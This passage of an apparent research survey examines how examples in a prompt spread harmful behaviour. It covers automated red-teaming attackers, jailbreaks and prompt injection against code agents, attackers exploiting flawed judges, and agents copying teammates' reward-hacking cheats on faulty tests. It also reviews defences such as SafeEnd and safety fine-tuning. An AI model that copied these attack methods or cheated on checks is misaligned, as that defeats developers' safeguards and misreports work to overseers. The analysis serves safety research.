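Including failed attacks in the prompt therefore seems to help, perhaps because the red-team model can compare them with successful ones and learn what makes an attack work. But in this test GPT-3.5 was the attacker, the target and the main judge, and people reviewed only the middling scores. The gain might be smaller with an independent judge.

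A prompt pool resembles experience replay in reinforcement learning, which also stores past attempts and reuses them, but does so to update a model's weights. Because a prompt pool doesn't change the weights, a tester can end a misleading example's direct influence by deleting it from the pool. There is no such simple way to remove that influence once a model has trained on the example.

### Records of whole attacks

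Guo and colleagues stored much more than the successful prompt. Each record contains the goal, every tool the attacker used and why, the target's responses, the outcome and a short written reflection. When a new task begins, the system compares its description with those in memory and scores each record by

$$S = S_r + S_t - \rho L$$

where $S_r$ and $S_t$ are the similarities of the two tasks' risk category and detailed description, $L$ is the number of steps in the recorded attack, and $\rho$ is a penalty for length. At the standard value of 0.02, five extra steps cancel out 0.1 of similarity.

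To test the memory, the researchers shuffled 810 tasks and ran the attacker with and without it. The memory raised the success rate by about 9 percentage points against one code agent, OpenCodeInterpreter, and by nearly 10 against the other, ReAct. Sending the tasks unchanged succeeded 55.5% of the time against OpenCodeInterpreter and 56.7% against ReAct. Compared with the attacker's tools and repeated attempts alone, the memory contributed more against OpenCodeInterpreter and slightly less against ReAct.

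It is less clear what the attacker learns from the records. Loading 36 selected successes into the memory at the start didn't raise the success rate, which was 70.9%, compared with 72.5% when the memory began empty. Retrieving five records instead of one raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points.

With the length penalty raised to 1, two extra steps outweigh almost any difference in similarity, so the attacker mostly sees the shortest successful attacks. The success rate was 73.7%, slightly higher than with the standard penalty. In that test, though, the attacker could reuse records only from the same risk category, so even the least similar ones were fairly relevant. Within a category, a few short examples of successful attacks may be enough.

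### Lessons instead of attacks

He et al. argue that specific attacks often transfer poorly from one agent to another, but that decisions about how to search can remain useful. Their system therefore stores short lessons, such as when to try a different entry point or give up on an approach. Each lesson describes the situation, what happened and what to do next, with a label marking the experience as a success or a warning.

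The system finds these lessons by looking for turning points in a finished run, where a decision led to progress or to a dead end. In a later run, it retrieves the lessons that match the current situation. It can weaken or ignore a lesson that conflicts with evidence from the new target.

The researchers tested the memory with four attacking models on two benchmarks. It raised the success rate in all eight combinations, by 5.5 to 8.5 percentage points. This consistent gain is better evidence than any single result, because each run had at most 128 tests, so a gain of 7 points means only about nine more successful attacks.

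The system also keeps a map of the current target, which records the routes from outside content to harmful actions and whether each has worked. Removing this map reduced the success rate from 52.4% to zero. A drop to zero suggests that the rest of the system can't function properly without the map, so the result doesn't isolate the value of remembering. But within this design, knowledge of the current target matters more than lessons from earlier targets.

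Yuan and colleagues tested other parts of their system but not its prompt memory. They found that once the success rate was near its maximum, later generations needed fewer queries per success. They attributed this to knowledge passed between generations, but better program designs could have had the same effect.

Their tests show that the starting archive of programs matters. When they removed the stronger of the archive's two human-designed methods, the system stopped improving after the second generation. Like FLIRT, it depended heavily on good human examples at the start.

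### Training the attacker instead

OpenAI's GPT-Red is an attacker that learns from its successes through training, unlike a loop such as FLIRT, which needs no training. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) started from the weights of GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker against several target models, which were learning to resist it at the same time. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent main models.

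The first experiment measured how much an attacker model with fixed weights gains from its earlier attempts. The attacker tried to make a target break its instructions, either through independent attempts or in one continuous session where it could read the target's previous responses. With the same number of queries, it succeeded more often in the continuous session, and the advantage grew with more queries. This is in-context learning from feedback, although the attacker learns from failures as well as successes.

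Wallace and colleagues then compared GPT-Red with ordinary GPT-5.5, giving both the same tools. In one test, each attacker had ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. Each attacker could carry lessons from one attempt to the next and choose which task to try, much like the memory systems above. The two made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones.

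GPT-Red also had a higher success rate than GPT-5.5 and human competitors on prompt-injection scenarios from a 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans without querying the target and did considerably better with query access, but GPT-Red still outperformed it with the same number of queries.

The comparison is unusually well controlled because both attackers began with the same weights and could learn within a session. It suggests that reusing successful attacks in the prompt is enough to find the easier weaknesses, while training helps with the harder ones. The data-theft test had only ten tasks and three runs for each attacker. Some of the gap could also come from GPT-5.5's reluctance to write attacks rather than a lack of skill. GPT-Red's training concentrated on prompt injection, so the results are weaker evidence about attempts to obtain harmful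 answers.

The researchers found that a few examples in GPT-Red's prompt could steer it towards a particular style of attack. A tester could therefore combine the two approaches, using training to build general skill and examples to choose the style of attack.

### Repetition and drift

FLIRT repeated itself most when Mehrabi and colleagues replaced GPT-Neo with BLOOM, another small language model. With the scoring rule, 86.6% of attacks succeeded against the version of Stable Diffusion with weak safety settings, but only 39 of 1,000 prompts (3.9%) were unique. With the queue, only 3.1% were unique, so replacing old examples doesn't prevent repetition if the new ones are copies.

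Giving more weight to diversity increased the share of unique prompts but lowered the success rate. This weighting affects only the wording or apparent meaning of the examples, not the range of tactics they use.

Yuan and colleagues' programs became repetitive in this deeper sense. One family of techniques appeared in all ten generations of a run and another in eight. The researchers attribute this to GPT-5's training on published red-teaming research, which leads it back to the same designs. Rewarding attacks that differed from stored successes made the prompts more varied but didn't address the similarity of the programs.

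Trained attackers can also settle on a narrow set of attacks, as early versions of GPT-Red often did when they trained against only one target. Training against several targets with different weaknesses worked better. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed models, attacks that succeeded on one model often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

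A loop can also drift from its original aim. Each new prompt only has to resemble the current examples and pass the judge, so small changes can accumulate. FLIRT's queue is especially prone to drift because the hand-written seeds soon drop out, and then only the instruction specifies the goal. The stack was designed to prevent this, but it keeps every new prompt close to the same three seeds.

Later tools restate the goal instead of relying on examples to preserve it. After a failed attempt, Guo and colleagues have the evaluation program report what is still missing, for instance that the file the attacker should have deleted still exists. They found that this helped the attacker stay focused on its objective. Tests by He and colleagues fix the intended consequence in advance and count an attack as successful only if that consequence occurs and the record links it to the injected text.

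### Learning the judge's mistakes

If a judge wrongly marks a reply as harmful, a one-off test records one false success, but a loop can add the prompt to its examples and generate many more like it. If the loop selects examples by score, a prompt with a mistakenly high score can stay among the examples until higher-scoring prompts replace it.

To test FLIRT with unreliable classifiers, Mehrabi and colleagues randomly reversed 5%, 10% or 20% of the classifiers' verdicts. The scoring rule's success rate fell from 93.2% without the added errors to 89.0%, 87.9% and 77.6% respectively. They concluded that their findings were robust to flaws in the classifiers.

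The loop may have worked almost as well as before, despite the fall. If the reversed verdicts also counted in the final results, reversing 5% or 20% of all verdicts would by itself turn 93.2% into 88.9% or 75.9%, close to the reported figures.

But random errors are the least dangerous kind for a loop, because the loop can't learn to cause them. A real classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar inputs, and a loop can find and repeat that pattern. The experiment didn't test errors of this kind.

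In one of GPT-Red's training tasks, the target had instructions not to use certain symbols, and a simple program checked its replies. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, whose characters triggered the check, so it won without making the target do anything the rule was meant to prevent. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploited such ambiguous cases.

They used both programs and language models to reject invalid attacks, which received no reward. For attempts to obtain harmful answers, they also rejected prompts that already contained the harmful material and only asked for something like a translation, because the reply can look harmful without giving the user anything new.

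A check of the actual outcome is harder to fool than a judgment of the reply. On their largest set of tasks, Guo and colleagues ran the code in an isolated environment and used a script to check whether the harmful action had taken place. This works for deleting a file, but no equivalent check exists for whether advice is dangerous.

For such cases, people can review a sample of the results. Yuan and colleagues asked five people to assess 200 attempts by their evolved programs, which had used the HarmBench classifier for feedback. The classifier counted 151 attempts as successes, and a majority of the reviewers agreed on 138 of them. But of the 52 attempts that the reviewers judged to be failures, the classifier had counted 13, or a quarter, as successes.

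## Harmful examples that no attacker wrote

A conversation can fill up with harmful replies even when no attacker has spread harmful demonstrations over its turns. Once the model gives a harmful answer, that answer becomes part of the prompt for the next one, where it is very similar to a harmful demonstration. Harmful output can build up in the same way when AI agents, which use a model to carry out tasks with tools, read one another's work.

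### Offensive replies in long dialogues

Perez and colleagues looked for this effect in the Gopher chatbot. They had the red-team model and the chatbot talk for up to 16 turns, eight each, and generated 4,000 dialogues with each of four methods. The red-team model tried to provoke the chatbot in three of the methods and played an ordinary speaker in the fourth, for comparison.

With all three provoking methods, the share of offensive replies tended to rise as the dialogue went on. The researchers also looked at dialogues that opened with one to seven offensive replies in a row. With all four methods, the longer this run was, the more likely the next reply was to be offensive. They concluded that offensive replies lead to more offensive replies, and that developers should end such dialogues as early as possible.

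But the same pattern could appear if some conversations were harder than others. Suppose that no reply affects another, and that each reply has a 60% chance of being offensive in one conversation out of ten and a 2% chance in the rest. The chance that a first reply is offensive is then about 8%. After one offensive reply it is 47%, and after two it is 59%, because a conversation with two offensive replies is almost certainly one of the hard ones.

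The rise over the course of the dialogues is harder to explain this way. If each conversation had a fixed difficulty and the replies didn't affect one another, the average share of offensive replies would stay level from turn to turn. But the chatbot's own earlier replies need not have caused the rise. The red-team model could read the whole conversation and may have become more provocative. The prompt also grew longer, and some dialogues ended early, so the later turns came from a different mix of conversations.

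*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) offers some evidence that harsher questions don't fully explain why replies become less safe during a conversation. In one set of branching conversations with a Llama model, the share of safe replies fell from nearly all to about 45% by the eleventh message. The replies kept getting worse even as the simulated user's messages became safer. But the earlier harmful requests were still in the prompt, so this doesn't show that the model's own replies caused the decline.

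### Editing the earlier replies

A more direct test is to change an earlier reply and leave everything before it the same. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, did this with nine chatbots and simulated users who had vulnerabilities such as depression or mania. A judge scored how concerning each reply was, from 1 to 10. At the first reply that scored 7 or more, the researchers split the conversation into one branch that kept the reply and another that replaced it with a safer version.

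Across 482 split conversations, the chatbot's next reply was less concerning after the safer version. The difference lasted for the five turns tested, with no significant decline. Both branches began with the same user and messages, so the difficulty of the conversation can't explain the difference.

The effect was modest, though, at about 0.4, apparently in points on the judge's scale. The judge also read the preceding conversation, including the original reply or its replacement, which may have influenced the later scores. The simulated user could also respond differently to a safer reply, so part of the improvement may have come from changes in the user's messages.

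Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ruled out that last possibility by replaying the same user messages. In ordinary tasks such as coding and mathematics, they replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", and the average score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone badly, most replacements changed nothing, but in nearly two-thirds of the conversations at least one improved the result. A single reply can apparently matter a good deal, although some of these improvements would have happened if the model had tried again without any replacement.

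In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the history's content from the effect of its length. They asked models to keep a running total over many turns, and wrote the earlier answers themselves to control the share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect when the history was correct, but mistakes in it still made them less accurate.

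Qwen3 models that reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models more to give the right answer than to continue the text. The models also did not refer to the earlier answers in their reasoning. This is encouraging, but a wrong sum is very different from a harmful reply, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning would also protect against harmful replies.

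### Bad advice and unrelated questions

All these examples lead a model to produce more of the same kind of behaviour they show. Emergent misalignment is a wider effect, in which a model that learns one narrow kind of bad behaviour also gives bad answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers first saw it after fine-tuning. In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that examples in a prompt could cause it too.

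Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested when this happens. They put eight pieces of reckless advice, about either money or extreme sports, in a prompt and then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro about other things. The advice appeared either as question-and-answer demonstrations or as documents to consult, which contained the same answers. A judge scored the replies for alignment and coherence, and people who didn't know which version had produced each reply confirmed the main result.

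On 35 questions chosen to be unrelated to money, physical risk or similar subjects, the model gave misaligned answers 28.6% of the time after the financial demonstrations and 31.4% after the sports ones. For example, when someone asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, it recommended cutting off their social support to force them to adapt. With documents, the rates were 1.1% and 1.4%.

The effect of the harmful text therefore also depended on whether the prompt presented the advice as behaviour to continue. Liu and colleagues also placed the harmful answers in a real multi-turn history, as the assistant's own earlier replies. When an ordinary question followed, the rate of misaligned answers was at most 4.8%. When the final message also asked the model to keep to the same style and way of making decisions, the rate rose by about 45 percentage points on Gemini. On Grok 4.1 it reached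 35.2% for finance and 19.0% for sports. In a separate test, a request to continue safe advice produced no misaligned answers.

So a bad reply from a model doesn't necessarily affect its later answers on other subjects. This is consistent with the 2022 dialogues, because the other speaker in those often kept provoking the chatbot.

The effect also depends on the model. With financial demonstrations, the gap between the two versions was only 10.9 points on Grok 4.1. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no effect, and several open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect even with 128 demonstrations. On Gemini, two to eight financial examples worked best and longer prompts led to more refusals, whereas in many-shot jailbreaking more demonstrations usually make the attack stronger. Perhaps a long run of reckless advice makes it more obvious that something is wrong, but the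 study didn't test this.

The examples don't have to be harmful. For *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave models true, innocuous facts about Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and taste in music. The facts were written in the first person and didn't name him. With about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B began to identify itself as Hitler, and with 15 it did so almost every time. Its average alignment score on 38 other questions fell from about 91 to 74 out of 100 as the number of facts rose to 32.

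This fits the idea that examples act as evidence about what kind of text comes next, since each fact makes one particular speaker more likely. Facts about German cities, Israeli dishes or birds, which don't point to a well-known character, had essentially no effect. But when a reader tried a similar experiment, the model's output often described the facts as someone's profile. Berczi and colleagues replied that they had seen this too, and that the effect is largely role-play. A model that detects a role-playing prompt and responds in character may pose less risk than one whose behaviour has changed in general.

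### Agents that copy a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that examples from other agents cause bad behaviour. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Vaid told them not to work around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code that passed the faulty test.

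Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, with a label showing whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

On its own, this comparison has the same weakness as the 2022 dialogues. The cheats in the record came from teammates working on the same problem, and some problems may have been more tempting than others. On the more tempting problems, an agent would be more likely both to see a teammate's cheat and to cheat.

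Other experiments avoid this weakness because Vaid wrote the record in advance. Agents got the same instructions and the same set of problems, and only the record differed. The record an agent saw therefore couldn't depend on how tempting its problem was or on earlier events in its team. The table shows the share of agents that cheated in one of these experiments, with 78 agents in each condition.

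| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

One example produced most of the increase, and chance can't explain differences this large. In the 2022 dialogues, an offensive reply could have caused later ones or just been a sign of a difficult conversation. Here Vaid inserted the cheat, so it must be a cause.

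Luna's cheating rate of 44% with no cheats in the record probably comes from a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In another experiment, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when their instructions contained that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without it.

### A method or a permission

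A cheat in the record could influence an agent in at least two ways. It shows how to pass the faulty test, and its "accepted" label suggests that cheating is allowed. To separate these effects, Vaid showed agents the same code with different labels. The agents copied it much more often when it was labeled accepted. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance lowered the copying rate from 96% to 68%.

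The label matters, but 68% is still far above the rate for agents working alone. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. An example can evidently spread a forbidden method even when it comes with clear disapproval.

Vaid also presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt. In that case, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when the same code appeared under a teammate's name.

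The effect carried over to new problems within the same conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. Many of the agents who saw the cheat had presumably cheated on the first problem themselves, so they may have been following their own code the second time. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first, the rates were 39% if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32% if it had not, so most of the effect seems to depend on having the earlier work in the prompt.

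### Where the effect fails

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and let every agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, where honest agents gave no warnings, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On another, none of the 3,055 other agents cheated, although each network again contained a planted cheater. Vaid used only programming problems with a faulty test, and this result suggests that the effect can vary from strong to absent even among those.

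Models differ just as much. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's tests, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Every OpenAI model in the study cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. But *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite order. Agents received 3, 5 or 10 pieces of code from a model that had learned to cheat in training. With one kind of cheat, Claude Opus 4.7 produced cheating code 51.5%, 73.6% and 84.9% of the time, while GPT-5.5 stayed below 1%. The studies used different cheats and different versions of the models, so neither ranking is strong evidence about a developer's models in general.

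It is also uncertain how much of this happens outside experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which agents seem to have learned ways of cheating from one another through a shared message board. But an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so it is unclear how strongly the cheating spread.

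## Defences in training, in the prompt and around the model

A developer can train a model to resist harmful demonstrations, add text to the prompt to counter them, or use separate systems to check requests and answers. Each defence can make the model less useful, most often by causing it to refuse harmless requests.

### Safety training and the power law

Anil and colleagues used their power law to test whether more safety training would stop many-shot jailbreaking. In that law, $C$ sets how unlikely the harmful answer is at the start, and the exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly demonstrations make it more likely. The researchers tracked both during ordinary supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

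Both kinds of training raised $C$, the intercept of the line on a logarithmic graph, but neither lowered the exponent. Harmful answers became less likely in short prompts, but each doubling of the number of demonstrations still had about the same proportional effect. Reinforcement learning can also change how extreme a model's probabilities are in general, but further experiments suggested this wasn't the main reason for the higher intercept.

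The researchers then trained models on the attack. For supervised fine-tuning, they paired attacks containing up to ten demonstrations with harmless answers, then tested the trained models on attacks with up to 30. For reinforcement learning, they used a smaller model from the Claude 2.0 family and replaced the usual harmful requests with attacks, so that the scoring system penalised the model whenever an attack worked. In both cases the intercept rose again and the exponent hardly changed. Raising the share of attacks among the training prompts, even to 50%, made no qualitative difference.

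In a further test, adding more harmless demonstrations to the prompt no longer made the fine-tuned model more likely to give harmless answers, apparently because it already gave them without examples. But it could still learn harmful behaviour from harmful examples. This suggests that the training changed the model's default behaviour without removing its ability to learn other behaviour from the prompt.

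### What a higher intercept means for a limited context window

Real prompts have a limited length, so a high enough intercept could protect a model even if the exponent stays the same. For a hypothetical case where $K$ is zero, the table shows how large $C$ must be to keep the probability of a one-word harmful answer below 37%.

| Demonstrations that fit in the window | $C$ needed if $\alpha = 0.5$ | $C$ needed if $\alpha = 0.25$ |
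|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 2 |
| 256 | 16 | 4 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 8 |

With an exponent of 0.5, a context window 16 times as long requires an intercept four times as high. A model that was safe with the short windows of early 2023 could therefore need much more training before its developer can safely offer a long one.

Anil and colleagues accept that raising the intercept might be enough for products with a limited context window. They doubt this defence will last, because combining the attack with other jailbreaks can lower the intercept again, which shortens the prompt an attacker needs. They think a lasting solution would have to reduce the exponent or raise $K$, which caps the probability of the harmful answer at any prompt length. None of their training runs changed $K$ significantly.

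### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

Ackerman and Panickssery got a different result in 2025 with Llama 3.1 8B. They combined fine-tuning with input sanitisation, in which the company running the model strips users' text of the special tags that mark user and assistant messages. An attacker can still write a false conversation, but only with invented labels.

The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples. Some were attacks with 8 to 65 demonstrations, and each attack was followed by an appropriate answer. Half of these attacks used the real tags and half used invented labels inside the user's message. The rest of the training set was ordinary conversations and some number-sequence puzzles, included to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

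The table shows the share of inappropriate replies to attacks with 48 demonstrations, or 28 for the third set. A range means the two judges differed.

| Test set | No defence | Sanitisation | Fine-tuning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, set 1 | 44–46% | 1% | 2% | 2–3% |
| Harmful requests, set 2 | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, set 3 | 21–22% | 0% | 4% | 0–1% |
| Insults | 96–97% | 54–73% | 0–3% | 1–2% |

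Sanitisation alone stopped nearly all the attacks that used harmful requests, but more than half of those that used insults still worked. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that sanitisation did so well partly because a small model struggles to recognise a conversation with unfamiliar labels. A larger model might recognise it easily. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels in attacks on Claude 2.0, the attacks became, if anything, slightly stronger.

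The fine-tuning result is more surprising because the slope flattened as well. On two of the sets of harmful requests and on the insults, the slope after fine-tuning was zero or slightly positive, so extra demonstrations no longer made the harmful answer more likely. On the first set, the slope remained negative.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) think their fine-tuning worked better because it included attacks with invented labels. Without those, they say, the model didn't generalise beyond its training examples. But the two studies also differ in the length of the attacks. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten demonstrations and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery tested on at most 48, after training on up to 49 for harmful requests and 65 for insults. The flat slope may therefore show only that the model had learned to handle attacks of the lengths it was trained on.

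From the remaining slope on the first set, Ackerman and Panickssery estimated that attacks on the fine-tuned model would start to work at about 256 demonstrations, or 32,000 tokens. They considered this out of reach because they took the model's context window to be 8,192 tokens. But Kim and colleagues ran the same model on prompts of about 128,000 tokens, so a 32,000-token attack would fit. The forecast extends a line well beyond the data, and Ackerman and Panickssery suggested that training on longer attacks might solve the problem.

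### What the fine-tuning cost

The side effects in the 2025 study were small. The researchers tested for over-refusal with 200 harmless requests that look dangerous, and the fine-tuned model refused fewer of them than the original did. It refused toxic requests at least as often as the original. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversation, its average score was 7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85 before fine-tuning, a difference that chance could explain.

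To test ordinary in-context learning, the researchers showed the model strings of ones and zeros labelled "odd" or "even", without stating the rule. With 1 to 64 examples, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original. This suggests that blocking the attack need not damage legitimate learning from examples. But the training set had included fairly similar number puzzles, so a test further from the training data, such as copying a company's style of report from 50 samples, would be more convincing.

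The clearest drawback of fine-tuning appeared in long, harmless conversations. Two AI judges compared the models' replies and preferred the original model's in 53% of ordinary chats and the fine-tuned model's in about 20%. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. Neither model's replies were inappropriate, and the researchers expect that a larger and more varied set of training conversations would fix the problem.

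They also tried training the model on both the false assistant's harmful messages and the proper final answer, to help it better distinguish its own messages from others. This flattened the slope remarkably well, but they decided against it because the model might also have been learning the harmful behaviour.

### Refusals and warnings in the prompt

Many developers use a model through another company's interface and can't retrain it, but they can add text to every prompt. The In-Context Defence by Wei and colleagues places one or two demonstrations of refusal before the user's message, on the theory that examples can make a model refuse as well as comply.

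The defence did well in its original tests against attacks that don't use demonstrations. With two refusals in the prompt, the success rate of GCG strings developed on other models fell from 60% to 4% on Vicuna and from 21% to zero on Llama 2. The success rate of an automated attacker that rewrites its prompts fell from 20% to 2% on GPT-4. The defence was weaker when the GCG search took the refusals into account, and cut the average success rate only from 65% to 40%.

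The defence was also weaker against the In-Context Attack. Adding two example refusals to the prompt cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 8% to 1% when the attack used one harmful demonstration, but only from 87% to 56% when it used ten. The ten demonstrations outnumbered the refusals and also had a better position, because they came later in the prompt.

Anil and colleagues tried the same defence on Claude 2.0. Placing 20 refusals before an attack of 205 demonstrations lowered the attack success rate from 61% to 54%. They note that a developer could add more refusals to match a longer attack, but that having to do so would make the defence impractical.

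Warning the model worked far better. The researchers added a paragraph before the attack saying that the coming question might be a trick, and that the model should think about the intent and feel free to refuse. They also added a shorter reminder after the final request. With both, the attack's success rate was 2%, and it stayed low at every length tested from 8 demonstrations upwards.

(The paper gives two descriptions of this experiment. The main text says the requests were about deception, while the appendix says they came from all the categories of harm. The appendix is probably right, because the earlier results for 205 demonstrations were 73% for deception and 59% on average across the four categories.)

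This comparison doesn't show that warnings are better than refusals in general. Part of the warning came after the request, while none of the refusals did, and that placement could explain much of the difference. The researchers also didn't test the warning on harmless requests. Its reminder that the question may be innocent might limit over-refusal, but a developer would need to measure this before adding the warning to every customer's prompt.

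### Moving the refusal to the end

Chen and colleagues directly tested how the position of a refusal example affects attack success. Their defence, SafeEnd, adds a single example after the user's request. In this example, which is always the same, someone asks how to get around security checks and the assistant briefly declines. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3.1 8B with the example in different places. Crescendo is an attack that leads a conversation towards a harmful request step by step.

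| Position of the refusal | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Crescendo, HarmBench | Crescendo, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% | 74.8% | 77.0% | 86.2% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 69.0% | 71.5% | 80.3% |
| Middle of the attack | 42.5% | 51.2% | 55.8% | 63.0% |
| After the request | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

One refusal at the start lowered the many-shot rates by about 6 points, close to the 7 points that Anil and colleagues got from 20 refusals in the same place. The In-Context Defence therefore seems to do poorly against long attacks more because of where the refusals are placed than because of how many there are. This fits Dai and Patel's finding that harmful demonstrations influenced three of their four models most when the demonstrations came last.

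With the defence in place, attack success rates stayed at or below about 4% on all four models in that test, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as the number of demonstrations grew from 32 to 256. The defence adds about 0.05 seconds to each answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for the In-Context Defence with ten refusals.

Chen and colleagues compared a refusal example in the middle of the prompt with one at the end, after the request, but didn't report a test with it just before the request. The fall from 42.5% to 4.2% could therefore come from the example being late in the prompt or from it coming after the request. Before the request, the example is one more piece of context, but after the request it is the last thing the model reads before it writes, and the model may simply continue in the same way.

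### Better judgement or just another refusal

If SafeEnd restores the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, the model should refuse only the harmful ones. If it works only because the last refusal prompts another, the model should also refuse more harmless requests. Chen and colleagues measured wrongful refusals with XSTest, which contains safe questions that sound dangerous, and OKTest, which covers more everyday questions. The table shows the results for two models. MUSE is a defence that fine-tunes the model on multi-turn attacks.

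| Defence | Llama, XSTest | Llama, OKTest | Qwen, XSTest | Qwen, OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0% | 8.0% | 19.3% | 1.6% |
| SafeEnd | 9.2% | 8.4% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| MUSE | 28.0% | 17.0% | 25.6% | 11.6% |

Scores on ordinary tasks barely changed either. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 78.1% to 77.8%, and GPT-4o's from 93.8% to 93.6%. A model that repeated the last refusal would have failed nearly all of these questions, so the models were not simply doing that, at least when a harmless request arrived on its own.

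But in an attack, the request follows dozens of harmful exchanges, and the extra refusal might then lead the model to decline whatever comes next. The paper does not report a test of this, which would put a harmless request after harmful demonstrations. Such a case could easily arise in practice, for example if a moderator pasted in a long record of abusive messages and asked how many different people wrote them.

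The results for other attacks make it more plausible that SafeEnd produces me-too refusals. Without SafeEnd, Crescendo and another multi-turn attack had success rates of 36% to 100% across four models and two sets of requests. With it, all 16 rates fell to zero. These attacks approach their goal gradually, so some of the later messages probably look fairly innocent by themselves, and a model that judged each request on its merits would be expected to make a few mistakes. A perfect score is easier to explain if the added refusal makes the model decline almost anything in a suspicious conversation.

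That might be an acceptable trade for some products, but it would differ from the result in the paper, where Chen and colleagues describe the refusal as pulling the model's internal representation of the request back to the harmful side. Putting a harmless question and answer in the same position would also help check whether the refusal matters or whether any text between the request and the reply would disrupt the attack.

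### Adding safe examples only when a request looks risky

Zhang and colleagues found a larger drop in performance when they added safe demonstrations to every prompt. With five demonstrations, Qwen3-VL-8B's average score on ordinary image and text tasks fell from 72.1 to 70.3. Their 2026 defence therefore uses a small separate classifier, which gives each request and its context a risk score between 0 and 1.

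If the score is low, the system leaves the prompt alone. If it is very high, the system refuses without consulting the main model. For scores in between, it inserts the safe demonstrations just before the request. The researchers set the two thresholds by training, with one penalty for poor answers to harmless questions and another for unsafe answers to harmful ones.

These are the results for text attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B:

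| Defence | Attack success rate | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.1% | 72.1 |
| In-Context Defence | 41.0% | 71.6 |
| Safe demonstrations in every prompt | 36.5% | 70.3 |
| Safe demonstrations when risky | 24.4% | 71.5 |

The gated version was the safest and nearly the least costly. It still let through almost a quarter of the attacks, far more than SafeEnd did, but the attacks it faced were harder because they included optimised alterations.

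Most of the protection came from the demonstrations. The system added them to 78% of harmful text requests, refused 22%, and let fewer than 1% through unchanged. Attacks succeeded 45.1% of the time with refusals alone and 30.1% of the time with demonstrations alone.

The last figure is odd because it is lower than the 36.5% for adding demonstrations to every prompt, even though a gate can't add them to more prompts than that. The demonstrations or their position must have differed between the two versions, so the table doesn't isolate the gate's effect on safety. It makes sense, though, that leaving harmless prompts alone would preserve the model's usefulness.

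The 30.1% result also helps to fill the gap in the SafeEnd experiment. In the test that produced it, the safe examples came immediately before the request and cut the success rate by less than half. The two experiments used different models and attacks, but this is some evidence that coming after the request matters in itself.

The classifier adds between 9% and 18% to the time each answer takes, with the smallest increase on the largest model. When attackers adapted their inputs to get past the classifier, the success rate of text attacks rose to 45.2% at the strongest setting, not far below the rate with no defence. A more robust classifier reduced it to 39.2%. The researchers say that five fixed examples may not be enough against harmful demonstrations on many topics. They tested the defence only on open models, so its effect on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash is unknown.

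### Restricting what users can put in the conversation

A company can refuse to accept assistant messages that its own model didn't write, as ChatGPT and Claude.ai already did in 2024. Doing the same in a programming interface would cause more problems for developers, who have legitimate uses for such messages.

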